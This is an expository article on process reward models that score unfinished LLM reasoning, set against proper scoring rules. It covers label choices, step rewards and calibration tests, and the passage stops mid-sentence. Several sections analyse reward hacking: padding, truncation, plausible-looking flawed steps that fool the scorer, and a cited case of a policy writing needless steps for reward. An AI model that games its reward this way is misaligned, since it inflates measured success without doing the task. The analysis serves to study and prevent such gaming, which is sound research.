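# Do learned reward models behave like proper scoring rules for partial reasoning?

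## Scoring rules, reward models and unfinished solutions

Large language models solve hard problems by writing out their working. A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores this working before it is complete. It gives each part a number, often an estimate of the probability that the solution will end correctly. Developers generate many candidate solutions and keep the ones that score well. They also use the scores to train the language model to write high-scoring working more often.

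A proper scoring rule is a much older device, with roots in weather forecasting and statistics. It scores a forecaster on the probability she stated and the event that followed, so that she expects the best score when she states what she believes. Scoring rules are relevant to PRMs because a PRM's score is often itself a probability, and because the usual way to fit a PRM is to minimise a loss that is a proper scoring rule with its sign reversed. Training a language model on the scores might therefore give it an incentive to reason well, but it might instead encourage reward hacking, which raises the measured reward without raising what the designers wanted to measure. Examples include padding, which adds steps that raise the reward and do nothing for the solution, and truncation, which ends or merges the reasoning early because further steps would lower the reward. The model might also learn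 to avoid committing to anything a PRM could mark down.

### A problem half solved

How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5? Adding the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5 counts the 6 multiples of 15 twice, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

In reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the language model that writes the solution is called the policy. It writes in steps, such as lines or paragraphs, and each step receives a score. A prefix is the problem plus the steps written so far. When the policy stops, a program compares its final answer with 47 and gives an outcome reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not.

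Suppose that a particular policy, starting from the bare problem, gets to 47 in 40% of its attempts. Its first step comes in two versions, equally often. In step A it plans to count both lists and then take away the numbers that appear twice. In step B it adds 33 and 20 and announces 53. After A the policy goes on to a correct answer with probability 0.7, since it can still miscount the multiples of 15. After B the figure is 0.1, because the policy only occasionally notices the double counting. The two cases average out to the starting figure:

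$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.4.$$

The numbers 0.4, 0.7 and 0.1 are success probabilities, which are the chances that a specified policy, continuing from a given prefix, reaches a correct final answer. These probabilities depend on the policy, because a stronger one would recover from step B more often.

Nobody observes a success probability directly, so researchers usually estimate it from rollouts. A rollout is one sampled continuation of the prefix to a final answer, and if K of N rollouts end correctly, the estimate is K/N. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to label steps without human annotators, sampled 8 rollouts per step. The dataset behind *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 16 per prefix. Even with 16 rollouts, the estimate after step A has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so a value of 0.6 or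 0.8 would not be unusual.

A PRM learns from many such estimates and then scores new prefixes without rollouts. *FunPRM* (2026), a paper on code generation, defines the score of a partial program as the likelihood that it will lead to a correct final answer. A perfect PRM of this kind would output 0.7 after step A and 0.1 after step B. Other PRMs predict something other than eventual success. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), for example, human labellers judged whether each step was correct and reasonable.

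PRMs are easy to confuse with outcome reward models and value functions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes an outcome reward model as one that learns only from labels on finished solutions and predicts whether a solution ends up correct. A value function predicts how much more reward the current policy will collect from a given point on. If the outcome reward is the only reward and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the value of a prefix is exactly its success probability. A PRM fitted to the current policy's rollouts therefore predicts the same quantity as a value function and differs only in name and training procedure.

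### Paying for a forecast

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau opened *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) by remarking that checking forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because meteorologists could not agree on a scale of goodness. A scoring rule is such a scale. It is a function $S(f, y)$ that assigns a score to each combination of an event's stated probability $f$ and its outcome $y$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

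In the standard treatment, by Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ can never expect to earn more by stating some other $f$:

$$p\,S(p,1) + (1-p)\,S(p,0) \;\ge\; p\,S(f,1) + (1-p)\,S(f,0).$$

A scoring rule is strictly proper if the expected score under $p$ is highest only when $f = p$, so any misstatement lowers the expected score. Gneiting and Raftery trace the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least to Good in 1952. Higher scores are better in this convention, but much of the literature flips the sign and minimises a loss, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes.

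The Brier rule pays $S(f,y) = -(f-y)^2$. Its expected payment is

$$-p(1-f)^2 - (1-p)f^2 = -(f-p)^2 - p(1-p).$$

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is largest, at zero, when $f = p$.

The logarithmic rule pays $\ln f$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-f)$ if it does not. The expected payment is $p\ln f + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$, and its slope in $f$ is

$$\frac{p}{f} - \frac{1-p}{1-f} = \frac{p-f}{f(1-f)},$$

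which is positive below $p$ and negative above it, so again the best report is $f = p$. Unlike the Brier rule it has no floor. A forecaster who states certainty and turns out wrong loses an infinite amount.

A forecaster at the end of step A, where the true chance of success is 0.7, can report 0.7 or exaggerate to 0.95. Her expected payments under four rules are as follows.

| Rule | States 0.7 | States 0.95 |
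|---|---|---|
| Brier | −0.210 | −0.273 |
| Logarithmic | −0.611 | −0.935 |
| Absolute error, −\|f − y\| | −0.420 | −0.320 |
| 1 if on the right side of one half, else 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

Under the Brier rule, the exaggerator does better seven times in ten, losing 0.0025 where the honest forecaster loses 0.09. In the other three cases she loses 0.90 instead of 0.49, which outweighs the gain. Absolute error looks as reasonable as squared error but is improper, because the expected score keeps improving as the report rises, up to a false claim of certainty. Plain accuracy scores the two reports equally, so *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) gives it as an example of a rule that is not strictly proper.

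Proper scoring rules reward information as well as honesty. A forecaster who always says 0.4, without looking at the first step, is perfectly calibrated because the event happens 40% of the time. Her expected Brier score is −0.24. A forecaster who reads the step and says 0.7 or 0.1 is also calibrated, but gets a higher average score of −0.15.

The leftover term in the Brier calculation, $-p(1-p)$, is an honest forecaster's expected score. She cannot control it, and it varies between events. It is −0.21 after step A and −0.09 after step B, where failure is nearly certain and therefore easy to predict. This variation is harmless as long as she cannot choose which event she will face, as the classical theory assumes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that lists among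 its assumptions that the forecaster has no influence on the predicted event. A policy that writes its own steps has a great deal of influence on that event. If training rewarded it only for accurately forecasting its own success, it would score better by writing step B.

### Three places where the two meet

Scoring rules can enter the training of reasoning models through the loss that fits the PRM, the reward the policy receives from the PRM, or a reward that scores the policy's own stated confidence. Properness guarantees something different in each case.

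When a PRM is being fitted, it is the forecaster, and the classical theory applies almost unchanged. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives binary cross-entropy and mean squared error as the typical losses for a PRM that scores each prefix on its own. These are the logarithmic and Brier rules, respectively, with their signs reversed. If 11 of 16 rollouts from step A succeed, the cross-entropy loss against the fraction 11/16 equals the average logarithmic penalty over the 16 individual rollouts. Each rollout supplies a realised outcome, and the score with the lowest expected loss is step A's true success probability, 0.7. Gneiting and Raftery give the general result that fitting a model by maximising its average score under a strictly proper rule recovers the true parameter as the sample grows.

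A proper loss therefore pushes the PRM's forecasts towards the true probability of whatever the labels record, on average across the prefixes in the training data.

Paying the policy is another matter. "Payment" here is shorthand for a mechanical process: the training algorithm attaches a number to each piece of text the policy produced and changes the policy's parameters so that text with higher numbers becomes more probable. A step reward is the number attached to a step, computed from one or more scores. Wang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation and gave the policy a reward at the end of each step, where earlier practice gave one only at the end of the solution. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explicit formula for such a step reward,

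$$r_t = \ln q_t,$$

where $q_t$ is the PRM's probability that step $t$ is correct.

The step reward is only half of the logarithmic rule. The full rule gives a score of $\ln f$ when the event happens and $\ln(1-f)$ when it does not. The step reward gives $\ln q_t$ in both cases, so it never penalizes a forecast for being too high. A human forecaster scored this way would say 1 every time. The policy does not state $q_t$ itself, but the PRM computes $q_t$ from text that the policy wrote.

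Suppose there is a step C, a confident appeal to "the standard counting formula" that contains a slip. After C this policy succeeds with probability 0.2, but the PRM, taken in by the form of the thing, outputs 0.9. The step reward is −0.11 after C and −0.36 after A, so training moves the policy towards C and its success probability falls from 0.7 to 0.2. Had the payment waited for the outcome and applied the full logarithmic rule to the same scores, step C would have earned −1.86 on average and step A −0.61. (The full rule would not do as a reward either. Step B would earn −0.33 and beat them both, for the reason that makes failure easy to predict.)

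A PRM can make an error like this and still have an excellent training loss. If steps like C make up one in a thousand of the training prefixes, the mistake adds about 0.0005 to the average squared error, which is too little to notice. But a policy under training can write step C every time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly warns that if a PRM rewards steps that look plausible, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Careful data collection helps somewhat. Lightman and colleagues searched directly for steps like C by sending their labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer and a high score from the current PRM. However, they searched only the outputs of one fixed model, and a policy that is changing in response to the scores will produce other steps like C.

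Even a PRM with no errors would not settle the question. If the reward for a step is its score, a policy that has written step A can restate it and collect another 0.7 without getting any closer to 47. The policy's incentive depends largely on whether the designer adds up the scores, takes the lowest or rewards changes between them, and the loss used to train the PRM has no bearing on that choice. Even a prediction market, which rewards traders for each change they make to a running forecast, pays out only after the outcome is known (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2021, *Timely Information from Prediction Markets*).

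The early evidence for PRMs came from using them as judges. Lightman and colleagues had a PRM choose the best of 1,860 sampled solutions to each competition-style mathematics problem. It picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, against 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote among the answers. They did not train a policy on the scores. Wang and colleagues did, and a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on a set of grade-school problems, compared with 81.8% when it was trained with an outcome reward model instead. Rewarding a policy with a PRM's forecasts can clearly work for a while, but the proper loss does not guarantee that it will keep working as the policy gets better at finding high scores.

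A policy that states its own confidence is a forecaster in the ordinary sense. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model write an answer followed by a probability that the answer was right. They rewarded it with the outcome reward plus a Brier term computed against the checked answer, so the reward again depends on the realised outcome. However, McCarthy's assumption still fails because the model chooses the answer it is forecasting, and the outcome reward is needed to keep the Brier term from favouring answers that are sure to be wrong.

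### What a step reward would have to do

Properness is a condition on forecasts, but the designer of a step reward needs a condition on policies. Boeken and colleagues show the difference with an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm. A forecaster advises a client who wants an event to happen and will take whichever of two actions she rates higher. The event has a 0.5 chance of happening under one action and a 0.25 chance under the other. If the forecaster is honest, the client takes the better action and she expects a Brier payment of −0.25. If she rates the better action at 0.2 and is honest about the other, the client takes the worse action, which halves the chance of success, and she expects −0.19. Her forecast for the action taken is accurate, and nobody tests her false forecast for the other.

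Boeken and colleagues call a scoring rule incentive-compatible with the client's aims if the forecasts that maximise the expected score are exactly those that maximise the client's expected benefit. For reasoning, let $R(\pi)$ be the expected total step reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J(\pi)$ its chance of a correct final answer. By analogy, a step reward is incentive-compatible if every policy that maximises $R$ also maximises $J$. A policy that maximises $J$ need not maximise $R$, so $R$ can still be higher for the one of two equally reliable policies that writes shorter solutions.

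The outcome reward meets the standard because its $R$ and $J$ are the same quantity. A step reward is therefore useful only if it gives more frequent feedback and still meets the standard. A constant reward fails because every policy maximises it, including those that always write step B. The reward $\ln q_t$ fails with the PRM that overrates step C. Using the raw score as the reward at every step fails even with a perfect PRM, because a policy can keep restating step A until it reaches the length limit and never give an answer.

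Incentive compatibility is a weaker standard than it may seem. It concerns policies that maximise the reward, and real training stops well short of that, so a reward that meets the standard can still lead to very slow learning, while one that fails it can still bring early gains. The standard also measures success by the final answer. Lightman and colleagues point out that automatic grading gives full credit to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, and an incentive-compatible step reward can do the same. Such a reward can also encourage padding if it includes a bonus for length that is too small to outweigh any loss of correctness.

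## Choosing what the score should predict

Under a proper loss, a perfectly trained PRM outputs the expected value of its label for each prefix, whether the labels are fractions or only 0 and 1. Designers therefore decide what the score means when they choose the label. Such a PRM would score step A of the counting problem 0.7, 0.85, 0.9999 or 1, depending on which of the labels in use it was trained on.

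### Labels for what is on the page

Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels from people, who graded each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contains only easily verified computations. A positive step meets the same criteria and also makes progress towards the solution. Everything else is negative. A PRM fitted to these labels estimates the chance that a labeller following those instructions would choose a given grade. This estimate also reflects labellers' mistakes. To pass the screening test, labellers had to agree with the researchers 75% of the time.

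The difference between neutral and positive steps matters for padding. Early in the project, labellers graded several candidate next steps at a time, and the solution continued from one with a good grade. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but not very useful. Yet Lightman and colleagues found that the PRM was best at picking finished solutions when they counted neutral steps as positive. That choice does little harm when the candidates are ordinary samples, but a training reward that used it would not penalize true but useless steps.

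Usefulness is also hard to label. *PRO-Step* (2026), a paper on systems that search for documents before answering, used one language model to label steps and a more advanced one to audit the labels. Their agreement was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for search steps, and 0.12 on whether a reasoning step added useful new information, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last figure is rough because reasoning steps made up only 10% of the audit. A PRM trained on such labels learns one labeller's idea of usefulness or, if several labellers contribute, an average that barely separates useful steps from padding.

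Another common label covers the whole prefix. In *AutoPRM* (2024), which follows earlier work by Uesato and colleagues, annotators looked for the first significant error, meaning a step that is wrong or that makes the correct solution unreachable unless the policy revises it. Steps before the error count as correct and the rest as incorrect. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the first $t$ steps contain no error and 0 otherwise. Once $c_t$ drops to 0 it stays there, which suits a proof but penalizes a policy that backtracks. If the policy writes step B, notices the double counting and changes its answer to 47, the label is still 0. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines the label this way and treats self-correcting solutions separately.

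Lightman and colleagues arrived at a prefix score by multiplication. Their training labels stopped at the first incorrect step, so the PRM learned only from steps whose predecessors were sound. Its score $q_i$ is then the chance that step $i$ is correct given that the earlier ones are, and the chain rule of probability gives

$$P(c_t=1)=q_1\,q_2\cdots q_t.$$

A PRM that predicts $c_t$ directly needs no multiplication, because its latest score already covers every step so far.

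Correctness labels describe the text, so their meaning does not depend on which policy continues it. But how well a PRM learns them can depend on which policy wrote the training solutions. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues found that their automatic labels produced a better PRM than Lightman's human labels for judging LLaMA models' solutions to competition problems. They attributed this partly to having four times as much data and partly to the fact that the human labels covered only GPT-4's solutions.

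### Labels from rollouts

Rollout labels don't require a judge. For any number of rollouts $N$, the fraction that succeed, $K/N$, has expected value $p$, the probability of success, so a PRM fitted to this fraction estimates $p$.

One rollout is enough to train a model to estimate the probability $p$ that a partial solution will end correctly. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) define the loss for an outcome reward model so that every token of a solution is labeled with the solution's final result. Partway through a solution, this model estimates the same quantity as a PRM fitted to rollout shares. Extra rollouts only reduce the noise, since the variance of a label averaged over $N$ rollouts is $p(1-p)/N$. For code, *FunPRM* reduces the noise further by adjusting the rollout labels until a PRM trained on them predicts unit-test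 results on finished programs well.

Many PRMs use a different rollout label. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on "hard" labels, which are 1 if at least one of 8 rollouts reaches the right answer and 0 if none does. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used the same rule. All 8 rollouts fail with probability $(1-p)^8$, so the expected label is

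$$1-(1-p)^8.$$

A prefix gets a positive label if at least one of eight fresh attempts succeeds. This happens 57% of the time for a prefix with a success probability of 0.1, and 94% of the time for one with 0.3. A perfectly trained PRM therefore outputs 0.57 and 0.94, which are accurate forecasts of at least one success in eight attempts but overstate the chance that a single attempt succeeds. More data would not lower these scores, and any overestimation from imperfect training would add to them.

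The inflation preserves the order of prefixes but shrinks the differences between those with high scores. Step A, with a success probability of 0.7, scores 0.99993, so its lead over a prefix at 0.3 shrinks from 0.4 to 0.06. A user can in principle recover the success probability as $p=1-(1-q)^{1/8}$, but if the PRM output 0.999 instead of 0.99993, the recovered probability would be 0.58 instead of 0.7.

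The scores also drift downwards as a solution proceeds. In the counting problem, the any-of-8 score starts at 0.98, averages 0.78 after the first step, and averages 0.4 over finished solutions, where the answer is either right or wrong. The true success probability averages 0.4 both before and after the first step. Rewarding changes in the any-of-8 score would therefore penalize the policy, on average, for continuing.

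The rule makes more sense as an easily computed proxy for correctness. If any rollout reaches the right answer, the prefix probably contains no fatal error. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand and found that the hard label from 4 rollouts was right 86% of the time. More rollouts made the hard label less accurate, because some rollouts recovered from bad steps by luck and those steps were then labelled as good. The share of rollouts that reached the right answer, by contrast, kept moving closer to the human labels.

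Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested PRMs trained with stricter labeling rules on choosing the best of 8 solutions and on ProcessBench, a benchmark where a model must find the first wrong step of a solution or report that there is none. Results on both got worse as the required share of successful rollouts rose. This may be because correct steps on hard problems often have a low success probability. A correct step with a success probability of 0.3 gets a positive label 94% of the time under the any-of-8 rule, but only 19% of the time if at least 4 of 8 rollouts must succeed.

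*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) instead judges a step by its rollout share relative to that of the preceding prefix, and uses a fixed threshold of 0.5 for the first step or when the preceding share is zero. A perfect PRM would then output the probability that the step passes this noisy comparison.

### The policy that finishes the solution

Unlike correctness, success probability depends on the policy. A stronger policy might reach 47 with probability 0.98 after step A and 0.95 after step B, which narrows the gap between the steps from 0.6 to 0.03. A very weak policy might reach 47 with probability 0.02 after step A and 0.01 after step B.

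*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) calls the policy that supplies the rollouts the prover, and argues that very strong and very weak policies both make poor provers. A very strong prover succeeds after almost any step and a very weak one after almost none, so neither separates good steps from bad. The paper recommends a prover whose success rate separates the steps written by the policy in training, and tends to rise after the same steps as that policy's own success rate. Such a prover can be weaker than the policy it helps to train.

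One family of provers studied by Setlur and colleagues samples $K$ solutions and returns the best. With a perfect checker, such a prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, which for $K=8$ is the any-of-8 formula. A PRM fitted to hard labels thus estimates the success probability of a stronger policy that has eight attempts and a perfect checker. Setlur and colleagues found that provers with $K$ above 1, but not too large, were better at improving the original policy. Some of the inflation may therefore help in training, even though it makes the score a less accurate forecast of the original policy's success.

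The right value also changes as the policy trains. Suppose training raises the frequency of step A from 50% to 80% and changes nothing else. The success probability of the bare problem becomes

$$0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.1=0.58.$$

A PRM fitted before training still outputs 0.4, which was accurate for the earlier policy. *Math-Shepherd* reports results consistent with this problem. Before reinforcement learning, using the PRM to choose among 256 solutions to each competition problem gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards, the same PRM gave 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for a majority vote, although it still did better than the vote on grade-school problems. Wang and colleagues concluded that the PRM was not good enough to supervise the improved policy. They did not test how much of the reversal came from outdated success probabilities.

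Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, build some of the policy's expected improvement into the label. Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The penalty here is $1/\eta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, so a larger $\eta$ makes drift cheaper. With an outcome reward $r$ of 1 or 0, the label is

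$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\eta r}\big]=\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\big(1-p+p\,e^{\eta}\big).$$

This label is the highest value of success probability minus drift penalty that any policy could achieve from the prefix. For example, if $p=0.1$ and $\eta=2$, the best policy raises its success probability to 0.45 and incurs a drift penalty of 0.20, so the label is 0.25. The PRM's score therefore matches neither the old policy's success rate nor the new one's. As $\eta$ approaches 0, the label approaches the plain success probability. As $\eta$ grows without limit, the label approaches 1 wherever success is possible, like a hard label with unlimited rollouts.

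The table gives the scores of a perfect PRM under each label. Step C is the confident appeal to a formula with a small error in it.

| Label | After step A | After step B | After step C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error so far | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of successful rollouts | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| At least one of 8 rollouts succeeds | 0.9999 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Entropy-regularised, η = 2 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
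| Entropy-regularised, η = 10 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

The last two rows assume an exact expectation, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues estimated it from 16 rollouts. After step B, there is a 19% chance that all 16 rollouts fail, which produces a label of 0. At $\eta=10$ this lowers the expected label from 0.77 to 0.63, so the PRM's target depends on the number of rollouts as well as on the policy.

The gains in their experiments were modest. When a PRM chose among 64 solutions to competition problems, accuracy was 41.3% with the new label, 40.1% with hard labels and 39.7% with plain shares. The best $\eta$ was 1 or 2 for competition problems and 15 for grade-school ones. The method still depends on which model generates the rollouts. Extra candidates brought smaller gains when a stronger policy generated the solutions, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that a PRM trained on a weak model's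 rollouts gives low scores to steps from which only a stronger model could finish the solution.

### Correctness learned from final answers

Jia and colleagues object to rollout labels because the score of a step depends on what comes after it, but they want to avoid paying for human labels. They give each solution a single label, which records whether its final answer is wrong. The PRM outputs an error probability $u_t$ for every prefix, and training combines these into one prediction for the whole solution:

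$$\hat u=\sum_t w_t u_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{\exp(u_t/\alpha)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\alpha)}.$$

Cross-entropy then compares $\hat u$ with the label. A small $\alpha$ puts nearly all the weight on the most suspect prefixes, following the idea that a chain of reasoning is only as sound as its weakest step. Using only the highest $u_t$ did not work. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so the PRM learned to give meaningful scores only there.

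The loss is proper for $\hat u$ but not for each $u_t$, so the prefix scores need a separate guarantee. Jia and colleagues prove that, for a small enough $\alpha$, only the true prefix labels minimise the expected loss. Their proof assumes that the final answer is wrong exactly when some step is wrong, which is false when flawed reasoning reaches the right answer. It also assumes a limit on how much more often any correct prefix appears in failed solutions than in successful ones, which is violated when a valid step always leads to failure.

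Their main experiments used $\alpha=1$, which they chose on one part of ProcessBench. This value is probably too large for the theorem. If a solution goes wrong at its fourth and last step, the correct scores 0, 0, 0 and 1 combine to only 0.48, so the loss keeps pushing up the scores of the three sound prefixes. At $\alpha=0.2$, the same scores combine to 0.98. In a separate test on solutions with human labels, 0.2 was the best setting, and it nearly matched a PRM trained on the label of every step.

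Even with $\alpha=1$, the method found errors better than hard rollout labels did. On the same training solutions and base model, its average ProcessBench score (the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones) was 40.2, against 27.8 for hard labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues got 56.5 from the same base model with Lightman's human labels, so labels derived from final answers are still a poor substitute for human labels of the steps.

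### Correct steps or promising ones

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues hold that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, which is a settled fact, and that a value function should predict future success. Setlur and colleagues hold that the purpose of process rewards is to increase the number of correct final answers. In their view, a policy may need to take trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds a correct answer.

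A score that predicts correctness gives credit to valid steps that don't help reach the answer. A policy could start on the counting problem by listing every number from 1 to 100 with all its divisors, make no mistakes, and run out of space before it answers. Every prefix would be correct, even though the success probability is close to zero.

Scoring steps by success probability rewards flawed steps that tend to lead to correct answers. Suppose the policy counts the multiples of 15 up to 100 by dividing 100 by 16 and rounding down. It gets 6, which happens to be right, and goes on to reach the correct final answer, 47. Almost all rollouts from that step succeed, although the method is wrong. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues manually checked solutions with correct answers and found that a substantial share contained faulty steps, especially on harder problems. They also tested PRMs on 259 olympiad-level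 solutions with correct answers but faulty steps. A PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels located the faulty step in 1.2% of them, while one trained on human labels did so in 28.2%.

The same researchers compared PRMs trained from one base model on three sources of labels, and the ranking reversed between two tests. For choosing the best of 8 solutions, average accuracy was 65.9% with rollout labels, 65.3% with labels from a language model acting as judge, and 64.9% with human labels. On ProcessBench, the scores were 40.1 with rollout labels, 46.5 with the language model's labels, and 56.5 with human labels. The ProcessBench result is stronger evidence, because the best-of-8 averages differ by only one percentage point and are all below the 66.2% achieved by simple majority voting.

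Neither target rules out padding, because a restatement of step A is correct and leaves the probability of success unchanged. Gao and colleagues used a PRM with automatic rollout labels and saw a policy learn to write unnecessary steps for reward.

The choice therefore depends on what the score is for. Correctness suits a tool that shows people where a solution goes wrong, and its meaning stays fixed while the policy trains. Only correctness works for proofs and other work without a checkable final answer, because estimating success probability requires checking the answers that rollouts reach. Success probability suits a search that must decide which unfinished solutions to extend, as long as the rollouts come from the policy that will extend them. Such a search should drop a correct prefix that the policy cannot finish and keep a flawed one that the policy reliably repairs.

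Either target can work for choosing among finished solutions if the step scores are combined in the right way. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, since it is already based on the whole solution. The product or minimum of the step scores worked better for PRMs trained on human or model judgements.

They also combined the two kinds of label by keeping only the solutions in which rollouts and a language-model judge placed the error at the same step, about 40% of the data. Their final 7-billion-parameter PRM trained this way scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% at choosing among 8 solutions, ahead of the majority vote. However, the filter removes many of the cases in which a step's correctness doesn't match its probability of success, such as valid steps that make no progress and errors that still lead to a correct answer. The PRM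 therefore has few labels from which to learn how to score these cases, and a policy in training may well produce more of them.

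## Testing whether the scores are honest forecasts

Anyone who can run the policy can check a PRM's forecasts of success. The policy writes solutions to new problems, and the tester records the PRM's score after every step. The tester then has the policy finish each partial solution several times and compares the score with the share of these rollouts that succeed. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, sampled 8 solutions per problem and 8 rollouts per partial solution, so a ten-step solution needed 80 rollouts.

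### Measuring the gap

Let $f$ be the score of a prefix, $p$ its true success probability and $N$ the number of rollouts. The squared difference between the score and the share of successful rollouts has expected value

$$(f-p)^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{N}.$$

Papers on PRMs call the average of this squared difference the Brier score, and lower is better. The classical version compares a forecast with a single outcome ($N=1$).

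The second term is noise from the rollouts. If a prefix has a success probability of 0.5, the share of 8 rollouts that succeed has a standard error of about 0.18, and 29% of the time it is 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher. A perfect PRM would therefore look badly wrong on many such prefixes, and its average Brier score across all prefixes with that success probability would be 0.031 instead of 0. A tester can subtract the noise term using the unbiased estimate $s(1-s)/(N-1)$, where $s$ is the observed share and $N$ is the number of rollouts.

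Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the noise by grouping prefixes with similar scores into bins. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ prefixes, then

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{average score in } b-\text{average success rate in } b\big|.$$

Suppose one PRM outputs 0.9 after step A of the counting problem and 0.3 after step B, where the true values are 0.7 and 0.1. Another PRM outputs 0.4 after both. Leaving out rollout noise, the first has a Brier score of 0.04 and an ECE of 0.2, and the second has a Brier score of 0.09 and an ECE of 0. The second PRM has the better ECE even though it gives both steps the same score. Park and colleagues point out this weakness of ECE and report both measures.

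Adding rollouts or prefixes doesn't make up for a shortage of problems. All prefixes from one problem share its difficulty, so a test on 60 problems is a small test even if it covers thousands of prefixes.

### Six policies and one PRM

Park and colleagues mainly tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B because it was the best small open PRM on a benchmark of step-level judgement. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had trained it on steps where rollouts and a language-model judge agreed. Six policies generated the solutions, including two (R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B) that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The problems came from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which supplied 60 harder ones.

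The scores were usually too high. To correct them, Park and colleagues collected prefixes and rollouts on 500 other competition problems and used them to fine-tune the PRM for each policy. The new version outputs three numbers for each prefix, which estimate the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success probability. Fitting percentiles in this way is called quantile regression. The loss for percentile level $\beta$ and output $r$ is

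$$\beta\max(0,\,s-r)+(1-\beta)\max(0,\,r-s).$$

At $\beta=0.1$, the loss penalizes an output that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount, so the best output is cautious. The loss is proper for a percentile, just as squared error is proper for a mean. The table gives Brier scores for the original PRM and for the median of the corrected one.

| Policy | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
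|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.205 | 0.121 | 0.227 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.154 | 0.127 | 0.330 | 0.073 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.289 | 0.072 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.161 | 0.089 | 0.385 | 0.078 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148 | 0.083 | 0.414 | 0.069 |

For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.51 to 0.07. Overestimates accounted for almost all of the original Brier score (0.402 of 0.414).

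Most of the gain on AIME could come from recognising that these policies usually fail there. R1-Qwen-7B solves about 14% of AIME problems in a single attempt, and Llama-3.2-1B solves 0.4%. If their prefixes succeed at roughly the same rates, a constant forecast of 0.14 for R1-Qwen-7B would have a Brier score of at most 0.12, and a constant forecast of zero for Llama-3.2-1B would have a score of about 0.004 at most. But Park and colleagues fitted the corrected PRM without any AIME problems, so it had to infer the low success rates from the text. Simpler corrections did much worse on AIME. They map each score to a new one by a fixed rule, so a 0.9 on an easy problem and a 0.9 on a hard one get the same corrected score.

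Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, repeated the test with the same PRM and policies, using calibration data that Park and colleagues had published. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the Brier score was 0.716 before correction. An adapted form of quantile regression lowered it to 0.301, and their own method, which learns the whole distribution of success probabilities at once, lowered it to 0.295. Their quantile regression trained only a linear layer on the PRM's internal state, which may explain why it corrected less. It doesn't explain why the uncorrected score was so much higher than 0.414, so the size of the error seems to depend on the details of the test. Both studies found large overestimates and large improvements, but correction doesn't always help. When Ma and colleagues applied their method to another PRM, ReasonEval-7B, the Brier score for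 Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 rose from 0.143 to 0.216.

### Too few attempts

Overestimates matter when a system uses the score to decide how much computation to spend. As with the any-of-8 label, $n$ independent attempts include at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. To make this chance at least $C$, the system needs

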